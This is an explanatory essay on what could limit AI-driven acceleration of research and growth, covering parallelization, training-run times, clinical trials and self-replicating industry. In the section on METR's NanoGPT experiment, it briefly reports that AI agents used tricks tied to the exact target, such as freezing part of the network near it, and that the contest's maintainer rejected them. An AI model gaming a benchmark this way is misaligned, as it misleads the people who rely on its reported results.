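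Even if the limit is real, it applies only to predicting particular events. Climate scientists can estimate how many storms a region should expect in a decade without knowing their dates, and builders can design roofs accordingly. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but point out that in more complicated systems the statistics can also change unpredictably. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict. Individual neurons can behave chaotically or regularly, and nobody knows which matters more for the brain as a whole.

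The chaos argument is also weaker for control than for prediction. An error that doubles in two days grows by only 1.5% in an hour, so a machine that measures and corrects every hour doesn't need a 20-day forecast. A pilot handles turbulence by correcting continually, and a greenhouse keeps its crops at the right temperature whatever the weather. Chaos severely limits performance on work that requires committing to a decision long in advance, such as choosing a date for an outdoor event, but in much of the economy people and machines can wait, measure again and adjust.

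### How close machines are to physical limits

Another argument for low headroom is that some technologies are already close to their physical limits. Large electric motors, hydroelectric turbines and power lines already deliver around 90% of the energy they receive, so they can never become much more efficient. Long-distance messages have travelled at close to the speed of light for many decades. If most important technologies were this close to their limits, even brilliant AI engineers could improve them only slightly.

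But many others are far from their limits. A heat pump moves heat from a cold place to a warm one. For each unit of electricity, it can in theory deliver at most T/(T − T₀) units of heat, where T is the indoor temperature and T₀ the outdoor temperature, both in kelvin. For a room at 20 °C on a 10 °C day, this limit is 293/10, or about 30. Actual heat pumps deliver about four.

| Technology | Present performance | Physical limit | Possible improvement |
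|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | About 90% efficient | 100% | 1.1 times |
| Heat pump, 10 °C difference | About 4 units of heat per unit of electricity | About 30 | 7 times |
| Crushing rock | About 1% efficient | 100% | 100 times |
| Energy used per computation | Today's chips | Limit for conventional (irreversible) computing | Roughly 100,000 times |

Engineers won't reach all of these limits. For example, a heat pump at the theoretical maximum would need enormous heat exchangers and would work extremely slowly. The table also isn't a fair sample of technologies, since both sides of this argument tend to pick examples that suit them. But it does show that the remaining room for improvement differs between technologies.

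A limit on one device also need not limit the service people want from it. If insulation halves the heat that escapes from a house, keeping it warm takes half as much electricity, even if the heat pump never improves. If the heat pump also goes from delivering four units of heat per unit of electricity to eight, electricity use falls by three-quarters. Similarly, communication signals reached their physical speed limit long ago, but engineers kept increasing the amount of data a cable could carry, and companies moved servers closer to customers.

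A technology's price can keep falling even when its efficiency can't rise much further. A motor that is 90% efficient today could become ten times cheaper to build, and far more people could then afford the motor and the machines that use it. For growth, a lower price often matters more than the last few points of efficiency.

Demand for a service is also limited, however. Once every home is comfortably warm, better heating can only save money. If heating takes 3% of a household's budget, free heating is worth at most about 3% of that budget. The gain is this small even where performance could physically rise sevenfold, because heating takes a shrinking share of spending, which is also why farming is a small part of rich economies.

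### Low ceilings inside AI research

Some of the algorithms behind AI also have hard limits. A kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues note that other algorithms have already improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. If developers make every kernel twice as fast, training costs will halve, but only once. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so this one-time gain equals about seven and a half months of progress.

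Like a second process that AI cannot improve, a low ceiling can therefore produce a growth spurt. Gains from faster kernels may briefly make the feedback strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the feedback weakens as the kernels approach full efficiency, unless AI has moved on to something with more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for a ceiling on model capability. Algorithms could then keep improving faster and faster, making a model of a given ability ever cheaper to train without making the best models any better.

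AI agents are already finding gains of this sort. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) cites AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a 23% speedup for an important kernel used to train Gemini models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also let an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's performance by around 11%. Whether such gains continue depends partly on how many easy ones are left.

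### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. A human picks slowly and can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

λ·e^(−h·H − a·A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−h·H)

where H and A are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term is the fruit on the low branches, which both can pick. The second is the fruit that only humans can reach.

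Suppose agents can reach 40% of the possible improvements to an algorithm and find them ten times as fast per dollar as humans do. Suppose also that humans find about a tenth of the remaining improvements for every $1,000 spent on their work.

| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 39.7% | 39.3% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

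The agents find far more improvements than the humans at first, but the two are level once about $5,000 has been spent on each. Spending another $5,000 on agents adds almost nothing, while spending it on people would add more. The best plan is to spend the first $1,800 or so on agents, until another dollar would yield no more than it would if spent on people, and the rest on people. With a $10,000 budget, this yields 71% of the improvements, compared with 63% for humans alone.

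Most models of automated research imply that better AI permanently speeds up progress. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead brings a single jump, after which humans continue at their old proportional rate until the next generation arrives. New generations arrive so often that progress may look fairly smooth. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 an agent could advance a well-studied problem by about a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same post they put it at about a month.

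Agents could still set off a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose the apples are improvements to AI, and each apple makes the next robot taller. Progress then continues without further human help only if the robot finds enough apples just above its current reach to keep growing. The density of apples at the robot's height, multiplied by the extra height each apple provides, must exceed 1. A bare stretch of trunk would stop the process, even if there were many apples higher up. Nobody knows how the undiscovered improvements to AI are distributed, so the model gives a condition to test rather than a forecast.

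The model leaves out the new opportunities that discoveries create, which could matter a great deal. In October 2024, volunteers competing to train NanoGPT as fast as possible invented a training method called Muon. It cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. A human invention like this gives agents new details to tune, and so new easy improvements to find.

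### How far agents get on NanoGPT

In its NanoGPT experiment, METR (2026) measured the crossing point in this model as an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress than the humans on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

METR estimated the cost of the human work behind the NanoGPT contest's recent records. Two leading contributors said that six of their improvements, worth 9.8% in total, took about 140 hours. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and got about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It also gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each to cover their running costs and the chips for their experiments. The agents started from a version that trained in 86 seconds.

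The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so both models have horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR asked the contest's maintainer to review these two models' changes, and he would have accepted about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He rejected tricks that relied on the exact target, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. He described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs", though he praised GPT-5.5 for a better way of loading data.

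The size of the horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is probably unfair to the agents in some ways. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, partly because METR gave them 32 expensive chips to use continuously, while the human figure covers only labour. The starting version also included some improvements made by AI, so other agents had already made some of the easier improvements. The human figure also leaves out years of outside research that some contributors drew on, and including it would raise the human cost and lengthen the horizons.

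The agents stopped improving NanoGPT while there was still plenty of room for improvement. Human contributors had cut training time from 45 minutes to under two, and the labour needed for each further 1% improvement hardly changed as the time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If the task were close to its limit, each improvement should have taken steadily more labour. The plateau therefore reflects the limits of these agents, and better agents might make further progress.

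Newer results suggest that they do. The AI company Prime Intellect let agents work on another track of the NanoGPT contest. This track allows changes only to the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the network during training) and a few settings, and counts training steps instead of time. In the company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents needed about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time to reach 2,930 steps, only 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. In its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps. It had reached 3,010 after its first day, so most of the advantage came from continuing to work after that. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show what people would have achieved for the same money.

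METR saw the original pattern on other research problems with much older models. Agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead after eight. If agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's, the two curves will no longer cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined. By many definitions, AI research of that kind would then be automated.

### Vanishing returns to intelligence

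Research outside AI usually needs laboratories, instruments and patients as well as ideas. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the task model to a research team with a fixed budget. In this model, the gain from better AI depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which reflects the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

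Suppose the elasticity is one half, and machines account for a share s of research spending. If machines become q times as productive at the tasks they already do, the pace of research rises by a factor of

1 / [1 − s·(1 − 1/√q)]²

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to paying people, so Jones sets s at one-third. The table shows the results of his formula as AI improves at a fixed set of tasks.

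| AI's productivity at its tasks | Pace of research | Effect of a further 1% improvement in AI | Pace if AI does only half of the machine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33% | 1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.14% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.05% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.02% | 1.4 |
| No limit | 2.25 | None | 1.44 |

The first tenfold improvement in AI raises the pace of research by about 70%, and all later improvements together add only about another third. The last column is more realistic, because AI can't replace a particle accelerator, a microscope or a building. In that column, infinite intelligence speeds up research by only 44%. The ceiling comes from the tasks that AI does not do, as in Amdahl's law, and it remains even after the team has moved its money to those tasks as well as it can.

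Taking over more tasks has a much larger effect. If AI is unlimited at everything machines already do and takes over a quarter of the work human researchers do now, research runs 4 times as fast. At half, it runs 9 times as fast, and at 90% it runs 225 times as fast. Jones concludes that, at this elasticity, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI can do roughly half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. He applies this to the suggestion by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI may soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such AI would not make a field ten times faster if more than half of its researchers' work has to happen outside a computer.

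An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones gives some support for setting the elasticity at one half. It estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical result was close to that value. But the study looked at how people in a team combine, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones, like Charles Jones, also points to computers, whose enormous gains in speed have not made economics advance at anything like the same rate. He adds that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has not made drug design as a whole much faster. That example is weaker evidence, because DeepMind published the version he cites only in 2021 and a new drug commonly takes a decade or more to develop.

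The table's results depend mostly on the assumption that the set of tasks stays fixed. In practice, an AI that becomes a hundred times better at its current tasks will probably become able to do others, which a lab would then hand over to it. The model can represent this, but it can't predict how many tasks each advance in intelligence would add. That number should vary by field. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiment.

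Small accelerations can be worth a great deal if they last. Productivity growth of 1.8% a year makes people about 15 times richer over 150 years. Jones calculates that a 44% faster pace, or 2.6% a year, would make them about 50 times richer over the same period.

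## Experiments that cannot be hurried or run side by side

Benjamin Jones's research team can respond to a bottleneck by moving money to it. This helps if the slow part lacks staff or equipment, but money does not make cells grow faster. A biology project might need 12 rounds of experiments, each with one week of design followed by three weeks of cell growth. If every round depends on the result of the last, the project takes 48 weeks. If AI designed each experiment instantly, the project would still take 36 weeks, and a better AI designer could shorten it further only by reducing the number of rounds.

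The remaining 36 weeks are serial time, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Ten laboratories would complete ten times as many projects as one, but each project would still take 36 weeks. Cheaper cultures would let the team grow more of them without getting any result sooner. Legal delay, such as a four-week wait for an ethics committee's approval, also holds up the project, but the committee could decide to finish in a day.

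Researchers can sometimes shorten a biological experiment by using cells that divide faster. Human cells in a dish divide about once a day and yeast about every two hours, so an experiment that needs 20 divisions takes about three weeks in human cells but less than two days in yeast. The yeast result is useful only if it also holds for human cells.

### Fewer rounds, more cultures

If AI could halve the number of rounds as well as design them instantly, the project would take 18 weeks. One way to reduce the number of rounds is to settle several questions in each. If each question is a choice between two options, such as two versions of a gene, testing two choices together takes four cultures, one for each combination. Testing all 12 together takes 2^12, or 4,096 cultures.

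| Choices per round | Rounds | Cultures per round | Total cultures | Weeks, with instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 48 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 128 | 6 |
| 12 | 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3 |

The first halving of the time needs no extra cultures, but the last, from six weeks to three, needs 32 times as many. If the choices don't affect one another, statisticians can estimate all 12 effects from a single round of 16 well-chosen cultures. The full 4,096 cultures are needed only when any choice might change the effect of any other.

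All the faster plans require the team to know the later choices in advance. For example, the team could not have planned in the first round to investigate why the fourth culture turned an odd colour.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the length of such a chain of causes serial causal depth. He argues that human thought is often the slow part of the chain, because a laboratory that closes at night so that its researchers can sleep must be limited more by their thinking than by its instruments. Researchers who never slept would speed up such a laboratory, but in the example they would shorten only the week of design, not the three weeks of growth, which continue overnight. Many laboratories also leave computers and instruments running after everyone has left, so closing at night is not good evidence that work has stopped.

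### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Millions of automated researchers would need millions of different useful things to do at the same time. Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models leave out this requirement. His article, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Building a second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that repeats the first team's research adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one.

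The standard models do allow for some duplication, through the exponent p in the research equation g = R^p / A^d. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets this exponent at three-quarters, so twice as many researchers make progress about 68% faster. But the exponent stays the same however many researchers there already are, so ten thousand times as many would always make progress a thousand times faster.

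Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might eventually let them rebuild the whole factory quickly. Such tools can raise the limit on how quickly productivity grows, but the limit is finite at any given moment.

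He calls whatever raises this limit parallelization technology. It includes anything that helps researchers to divide a problem, work on the parts simultaneously and put the results back together. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. In his model, effective research input equals whichever is scarcer, the research effort available or the amount that parallelization technology can put to use. A simple way to add this to the research equation is

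g = min(R, P)^p / A^d

where P is the largest research effort that can usefully work at once.

With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises R by 1% and P by q%. If q is at least 1, the limit P keeps up with the workforce R, and the condition for acceleration is still the usual r > 1. If q is below 1 and P is the scarcer input, acceleration requires r × q > 1. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, so q would have to exceed 0.83 at the low estimate and 0.53 at the high one.

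The next table applies this to the optimistic end of that range. It assumes that r is 1.9, p is 1, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and P is the scarcer input from the start.

| Rise in P for each 1% rise in efficiency (q) | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | +39% | 1.3 years |
| 0.7% | +13% | 2.3 years |
| 0.53% | None | 3.8 years |
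| 0.3% | −15% | 8.4 years |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's three cases: an explosion at the usual speed, a slower explosion, and steady exponential growth. In the third case, automation may still raise the growth rate once, but the rate does not keep rising.

### Why past growth does not reveal the limit

Economists estimate r, the return to research, from past growth. Trammell thinks researchers (R) have usually been scarcer than ways of using them (P). If so, the historical record shows how progress responded to more research effort, but it shows only that P was larger than R, not how much larger or how quickly P was rising.

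This did not matter much while research effort grew slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts its average growth at 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. Chan and colleagues estimate that, even at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated AI workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, an increase that took the US research workforce seven decades. They acknowledge that economists have tested the standard equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

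The old estimates are still useful, because if r is below 1, progress does not explode in Trammell's model either. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on q, which nobody has measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with an earlier form of the argument, in which AI researchers would first split up the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further doubling of the workforce would speed up progress by less than the one before.

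### How much difference the limit would make

AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same training and knowledge of a project, without years of education, and they can exchange code and experiment logs. Trammell expects that switching from human to machine researchers could raise the limit sharply, though only once.

One large jump might be enough for most practical purposes. Suppose full automation begins with room for a hundred times as many researchers as the company can run. If q is 0.7, the workforce reaches the limit only after efficiency has doubled 22 times. Even if q is only 0.3, it takes between nine and ten doublings, which make algorithms roughly 700 times more efficient. The hundredfold margin is arbitrary, but the example shows that Trammell's argument is stronger against predictions of infinite growth than against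 predictions of a few years of extraordinary growth.

A company could also run fewer, faster researchers. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* suggests that a developer might go from about 5 times human speed to about 100 times by running only a million copies. Fewer researchers would duplicate less of one another's work. But in the biology project, a researcher who thinks a hundred times faster would finish a week's design in under two hours, and then wait three weeks for the cells. Speed therefore makes researchers easier to coordinate but does little to shorten experiments that must run one after another.

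Trammell himself lists other ways in which automation could speed up research without more researchers. AI systems may develop better judgement about which ideas to pursue, and they won't leave to found competing companies. Companies could also train them to think in more varied ways than a human team does, though at present they vary much less. Copies of Claude Fable 5 would share similar biases even if each were as clever as Einstein, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

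The argument also applies only to research. A second robot does useful work even if it is identical to the first, so a limit on parallel research does not affect Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation of 30% growth from adding digital workers.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT, for the same length of time. Researchers could see when extra agents start to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. Fixing the time matters because improvements also get harder to find as a project advances, which could look like a failure to work in parallel.

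His paper suggests a second test that uses past improvements to NanoGPT. Different people could have found these improvements simultaneously if each works as well without the others, but people probably had to find them in order if each works only on top of earlier ones. METR's history of the contest partly supports both possibilities. The records came from improvements to many parts of the system, which people could perhaps have worked on separately. But changes to the model's architecture dominated the early records, while improvements to the optimizer and kernels became more common later. This order may mean that later changes depended on earlier ones, or only that contributors tried the easiest part first. Removing old improvements one at a time, and in combination, would help distinguish these explanations.

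### Three-month training runs

More computing power lets an AI company run more experiments at once, but no company can run every possible experiment. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions of the model. With today's technology, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all. Developers therefore have to find good versions by training, in which some steps must wait for earlier ones to finish.

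A model learns in many small steps, each adjusting the numbers the previous step produced. A run of a million steps at eight seconds each takes 93 days. More chips can shorten each step by splitting its examples among themselves, until they spend most of their time exchanging results. After that, shortening the run requires faster chips, faster connections or fewer steps. Chan and colleagues regard training runs, which can last three months or more, as the most significant slow process in AI research. They cite Emberson and Edelman, who predicted in 2025 that the longest runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

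With enough chips, a company could start a three-month training run every week and finish a new model every week. But each model would reflect only what the company knew when its run began. If each model had to help design its successor before the successor's training began, the company could produce at most four generations a year, however many runs overlapped.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to go once around such a loop its generation time. He illustrates its importance with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI designs computers and each generation of computers runs the AI twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … approaches four years, so the model reaches infinite speed after four years. If no generation can take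 less than three months, speed never becomes infinite. Once computers reach that limit, their speed doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year.

Ord proves a general version of this result. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if it rises without bound and generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If each generation takes some minimum time, this cannot happen, however large the gains per generation. Models that treat feedback as instantaneous hide this requirement, which is why so many of them predict infinite growth.

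If each generation of models takes some minimum time to develop, fast progress requires large gains per generation. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use, it rises about sixfold a year. Ten times that pace, sustained for a year, would mean roughly a hundred-million-fold improvement. With four generations a year, each would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last. That would be hard, because a company would have to make ten years' worth of progress at the present pace every year, with only four chances to learn from a full-sized model.

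Developers already avoid some of the wait by testing most ideas in smaller, shorter runs. They can also improve a finished model through further training or better supporting software. More efficient algorithms can shorten the run itself. If an algorithm needs only a tenth of the computing, the same chips can train an equally capable model in about nine days instead of 90. But the company may prefer to use the saving for another 90-day run that produces a better model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI that repeatedly shortens its own training. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that such savings can't reduce further.

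He also points out that generation times differ enormously between improvement loops. An AI could revise the software around a model in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. In the scenario he finds most plausible, automation shortens the slower loops until they reach some minimum. Growth speeds up while the loops are shortening, then continues at a very fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off as capability approaches a ceiling.

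The minimum is unknown. Ord suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and later reinforcement learning. Those figures would show whether three months is close to a real limit or just the length of run companies currently find worthwhile.

### What takes the time in a clinical trial

Development cycles are much longer in medicine than in AI research. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association, calculated that drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval.

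| Stage | Average length | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 2.3 years | Raising the dose in steps and watching for harm |
| Phase 2: first evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | Finding patients, following them and deciding whether to continue |
| Phase 3: large comparative trials | 3.3 years | Recruiting many patients and waiting for their health to change |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Preparing the application and checking the evidence |

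These averages include recruitment, planning and pauses as well as biological waiting. The main trial of lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, allows a rough separation. Recruiting 1,795 patients took two years, from March 2019 to March 2021, and each patient's treatment lasted 18 months. The results came out in September 2022, and the United States granted full approval in July 2023. Of the 52 months from first recruitment to full approval, only the last patients' 18 months of treatment were biological waiting. If recruitment, analysis and review had taken no time, the process would have been about 2.9 times as fast.

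A more effective drug could shorten the biological part too. Lecanemab slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months. If patients decline steadily, a drug that stopped the decline immediately would produce the same difference from the placebo group after about five months. Alternatively, an 18-month trial of such a drug could give the same statistical confidence with about 130 patients instead of the lecanemab trial's 1,795, because the number of patients needed falls with the square of the drug's effect.

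Safety testing is harder to speed up, because five months of treatment cannot reveal a side effect that appears in the third year, however well the drug works. For drugs intended for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines recommend data on at least 100 patients treated for a year. Regulators set this standard because some harms take time to appear.

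Some trials can finish much sooner if they enroll more people. Pfizer and BioNTech's main COVID-19 vaccine trial, which began in July 2020, compared infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. The number of infections depends on the number of volunteers, the local infection rate and the length of the trial, so ten times as many volunteers produce the same number of infections in a tenth of the time. With about 43,000 people, the trial recorded 170 cases in under four months, slightly more than the 164 required for the final analysis. Even so, the American regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half the volunteers. Enrolling more patients can't shorten an Alzheimer's trial in the same way, because each patient's disease progresses slowly however many others take part.

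### Amodei's tenfold estimate

Dario Amodei of Anthropic used to work in biology, and he takes these delays seriously. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he asks what would limit AI that was more capable than Nobel Prize winners and available in millions of copies. He lists five factors:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines take time to respond.
- **Need for data.** Extra intelligence may not help when the relevant measurements do not exist.
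- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are too chaotic or complicated to predict.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change can prevent the use of a discovery.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, however clever its designer.

Amodei thinks these factors would severely limit AI at first, but that AI would increasingly find ways around them. It might design a quicker laboratory test or a more efficient trial. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

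He bases this mainly on how biology has advanced. Much of its progress depends on fairly few breakthroughs, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and the same few researchers often make several of them. This suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Many breakthroughs could also have come sooner. Scientists first noticed the bacterial DNA behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Better researchers might have saved much of that time, but hardly all of it, because biologists first had to discover what the bacterial system did, and some of those experiments depended on earlier ones.

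To be ten times faster, the 12-round project would have to finish in 4.8 weeks. With instant design and half as many rounds, it would take 18 weeks, which is only 2.7 times faster than the original plan. Even two rounds would take six weeks. The project can reach a tenfold speed-up only by testing everything in a single round or using faster-growing cells. A single round is impossible if each result raises a question that nobody could have foreseen.

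But Amodei is predicting the progress of a whole field, which can also run more projects at once. Ten times as many independent projects would produce ten times as many results a year, even if each still took 36 weeks. He makes this distinction when he explains why he expects a tenfold acceleration and not a hundredfold one. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time.

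Amodei's estimate therefore depends on how long the chains of dependent discoveries are. At 48 weeks each, about 108 projects could follow one another in a century. A decade has time for 14 projects of 36 weeks or 28 of 18 weeks. If the longest chain in a century of biology contains 14 such projects, separated by long periods when nobody had the right idea, AI could plausibly complete it in ten years. If it contains 80, AI would have to shorten the experiments. CRISPR's history suggests that missed opportunities account for many of the lost years, but one case, which Amodei chose because it supports his argument, can't establish how common missed opportunities are.

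The estimate is easier to believe for discoveries than for approved medicines. At the average of 10.5 years, a drug that entered its first human trial at the start of Amodei's decade would still be awaiting approval at the end. He replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that much better drugs would get through sooner, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. To cut lecanemab's 52 months to about five, the company would need a drug that stopped the disease completely, patients ready to start on the first day, and a regulator that reviewed the data immediately and accepted five months of safety evidence.

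## How fast chips, power plants, factories and robots can be built

Faster drug trials would still need laboratories, drug factories and chips to run the AI. Investors can pay for more of all three, but building them takes months or years. If robots eventually do that work, they can also build more robots, and the physical economy could grow about as fast as its machines can copy themselves.

### Machines that build machines

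Suppose a set of mines, power stations, factories and robots can build its own equivalent in time T. If the new set can start work only once it is complete, the stock of machines doubles every T. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is ready, it helps to build the rest, and doubling takes only about 0.69T. Growth is slower in practice because machines wear out and people consume part of what they make. The stock then grows continuously at the rate

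g = s/T − w

where s is the share of output spent on machines, including replacements, and w is the share of machines that wear out each year. The doubling time is 0.69/g.

| Time to build an equal set (T) | Doubling time with no wear or consumption | Time to grow a thousandfold on the same terms | Doubling time if people consume half and 10% wears out each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 2.8 years | 28 years | 28 years |
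| One year | 8 months | 7 years | 1.7 years |
| One month | 3 weeks | 7 months | 6 weeks |

Wear matters most when copying is slow. If T is four years, the machines produce 25% of their own value each year. If people consume half of that output and replacing worn-out machines takes another 10% of the stock's value, the stock grows by only 2.5% a year. With the same deductions, T has to be below about 1.4 years for the stock to grow by 30% a year.

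### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how AI-driven industrial growth might begin and how fast it could get. Forethought expects it to start later than the acceleration in AI research and to move more slowly. A company can copy a trained AI system almost instantly, but would need years to make millions of robots.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it could watch each task and advise them. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm are up to twice as productive as the average worker there, the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. Multiplying these figures probably counts some gains twice, because good firms are productive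 partly because they employ good workers. Doubling the number of builders would also require more cranes and cement.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories would together make all the parts and machines needed to reproduce the whole network, rather than any single robot copying itself. Forethought thinks that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the number of robots might at first double in about a year, and supports this with two rough calculations.

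In 2022, American manufacturers produced goods worth about half as much as their physical capital, so by one calculation they would need about two years to reproduce it. Running factories day and night and managing them better might cut this to a year or less. But the calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, which generally need more capital per dollar of output.

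The other calculation is how soon a robot would earn back its price. A robot that works three times as many hours as a person, at twice the average pace, does work worth about $240,000 a year at American wages. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years to allow for building new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would do the design and management very cheaply. But wages would fall if robots were plentiful, so the payback time is a better guide to early profits than to how fast machines can copy themselves.

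Forethought's own appendix ends with a looser figure of "a few years", which fits recent history better than one year does. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two.

Manufacturers also learn as they produce more, so each generation of robots should be cheaper than the last. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year, then in less than six years there would be 33,000 times as many robots, and the number would double every 11 days. But the evidence for this kind of learning comes from industries that grew over decades, and nobody knows whether the learning would continue when output doubled every few weeks.

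The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area relative to their weight for taking in material. Forethought points to living things as proof that very fast copying is possible. Populations of some bacteria can double within hours, fruit flies within days, and rats in about six weeks. It concludes that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

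Organisms prove that matter can copy itself this quickly, but a fruit fly eats food that plants and yeast have already made, and it doesn't have to produce materials such as steel. Forethought concedes that flies may be too limited to rebuild an economy, and suggests that tiny machines could multiply first and then switch to building larger ones. Nobody has designed a machine that could do this. Energy would eventually stop the growth, but 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion robots that each used as much energy as a human body.

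### What the whole supply chain needs

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy machinery, and machinery makers buy aluminium. Binder combines these purchases with data on the equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest growth the whole system could sustain, assuming that AI and robots do all the work but production methods otherwise stay the same.

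| What the calculation includes (each row adds to the one above) | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour, with machines running day and night except for maintenance | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 11 months |
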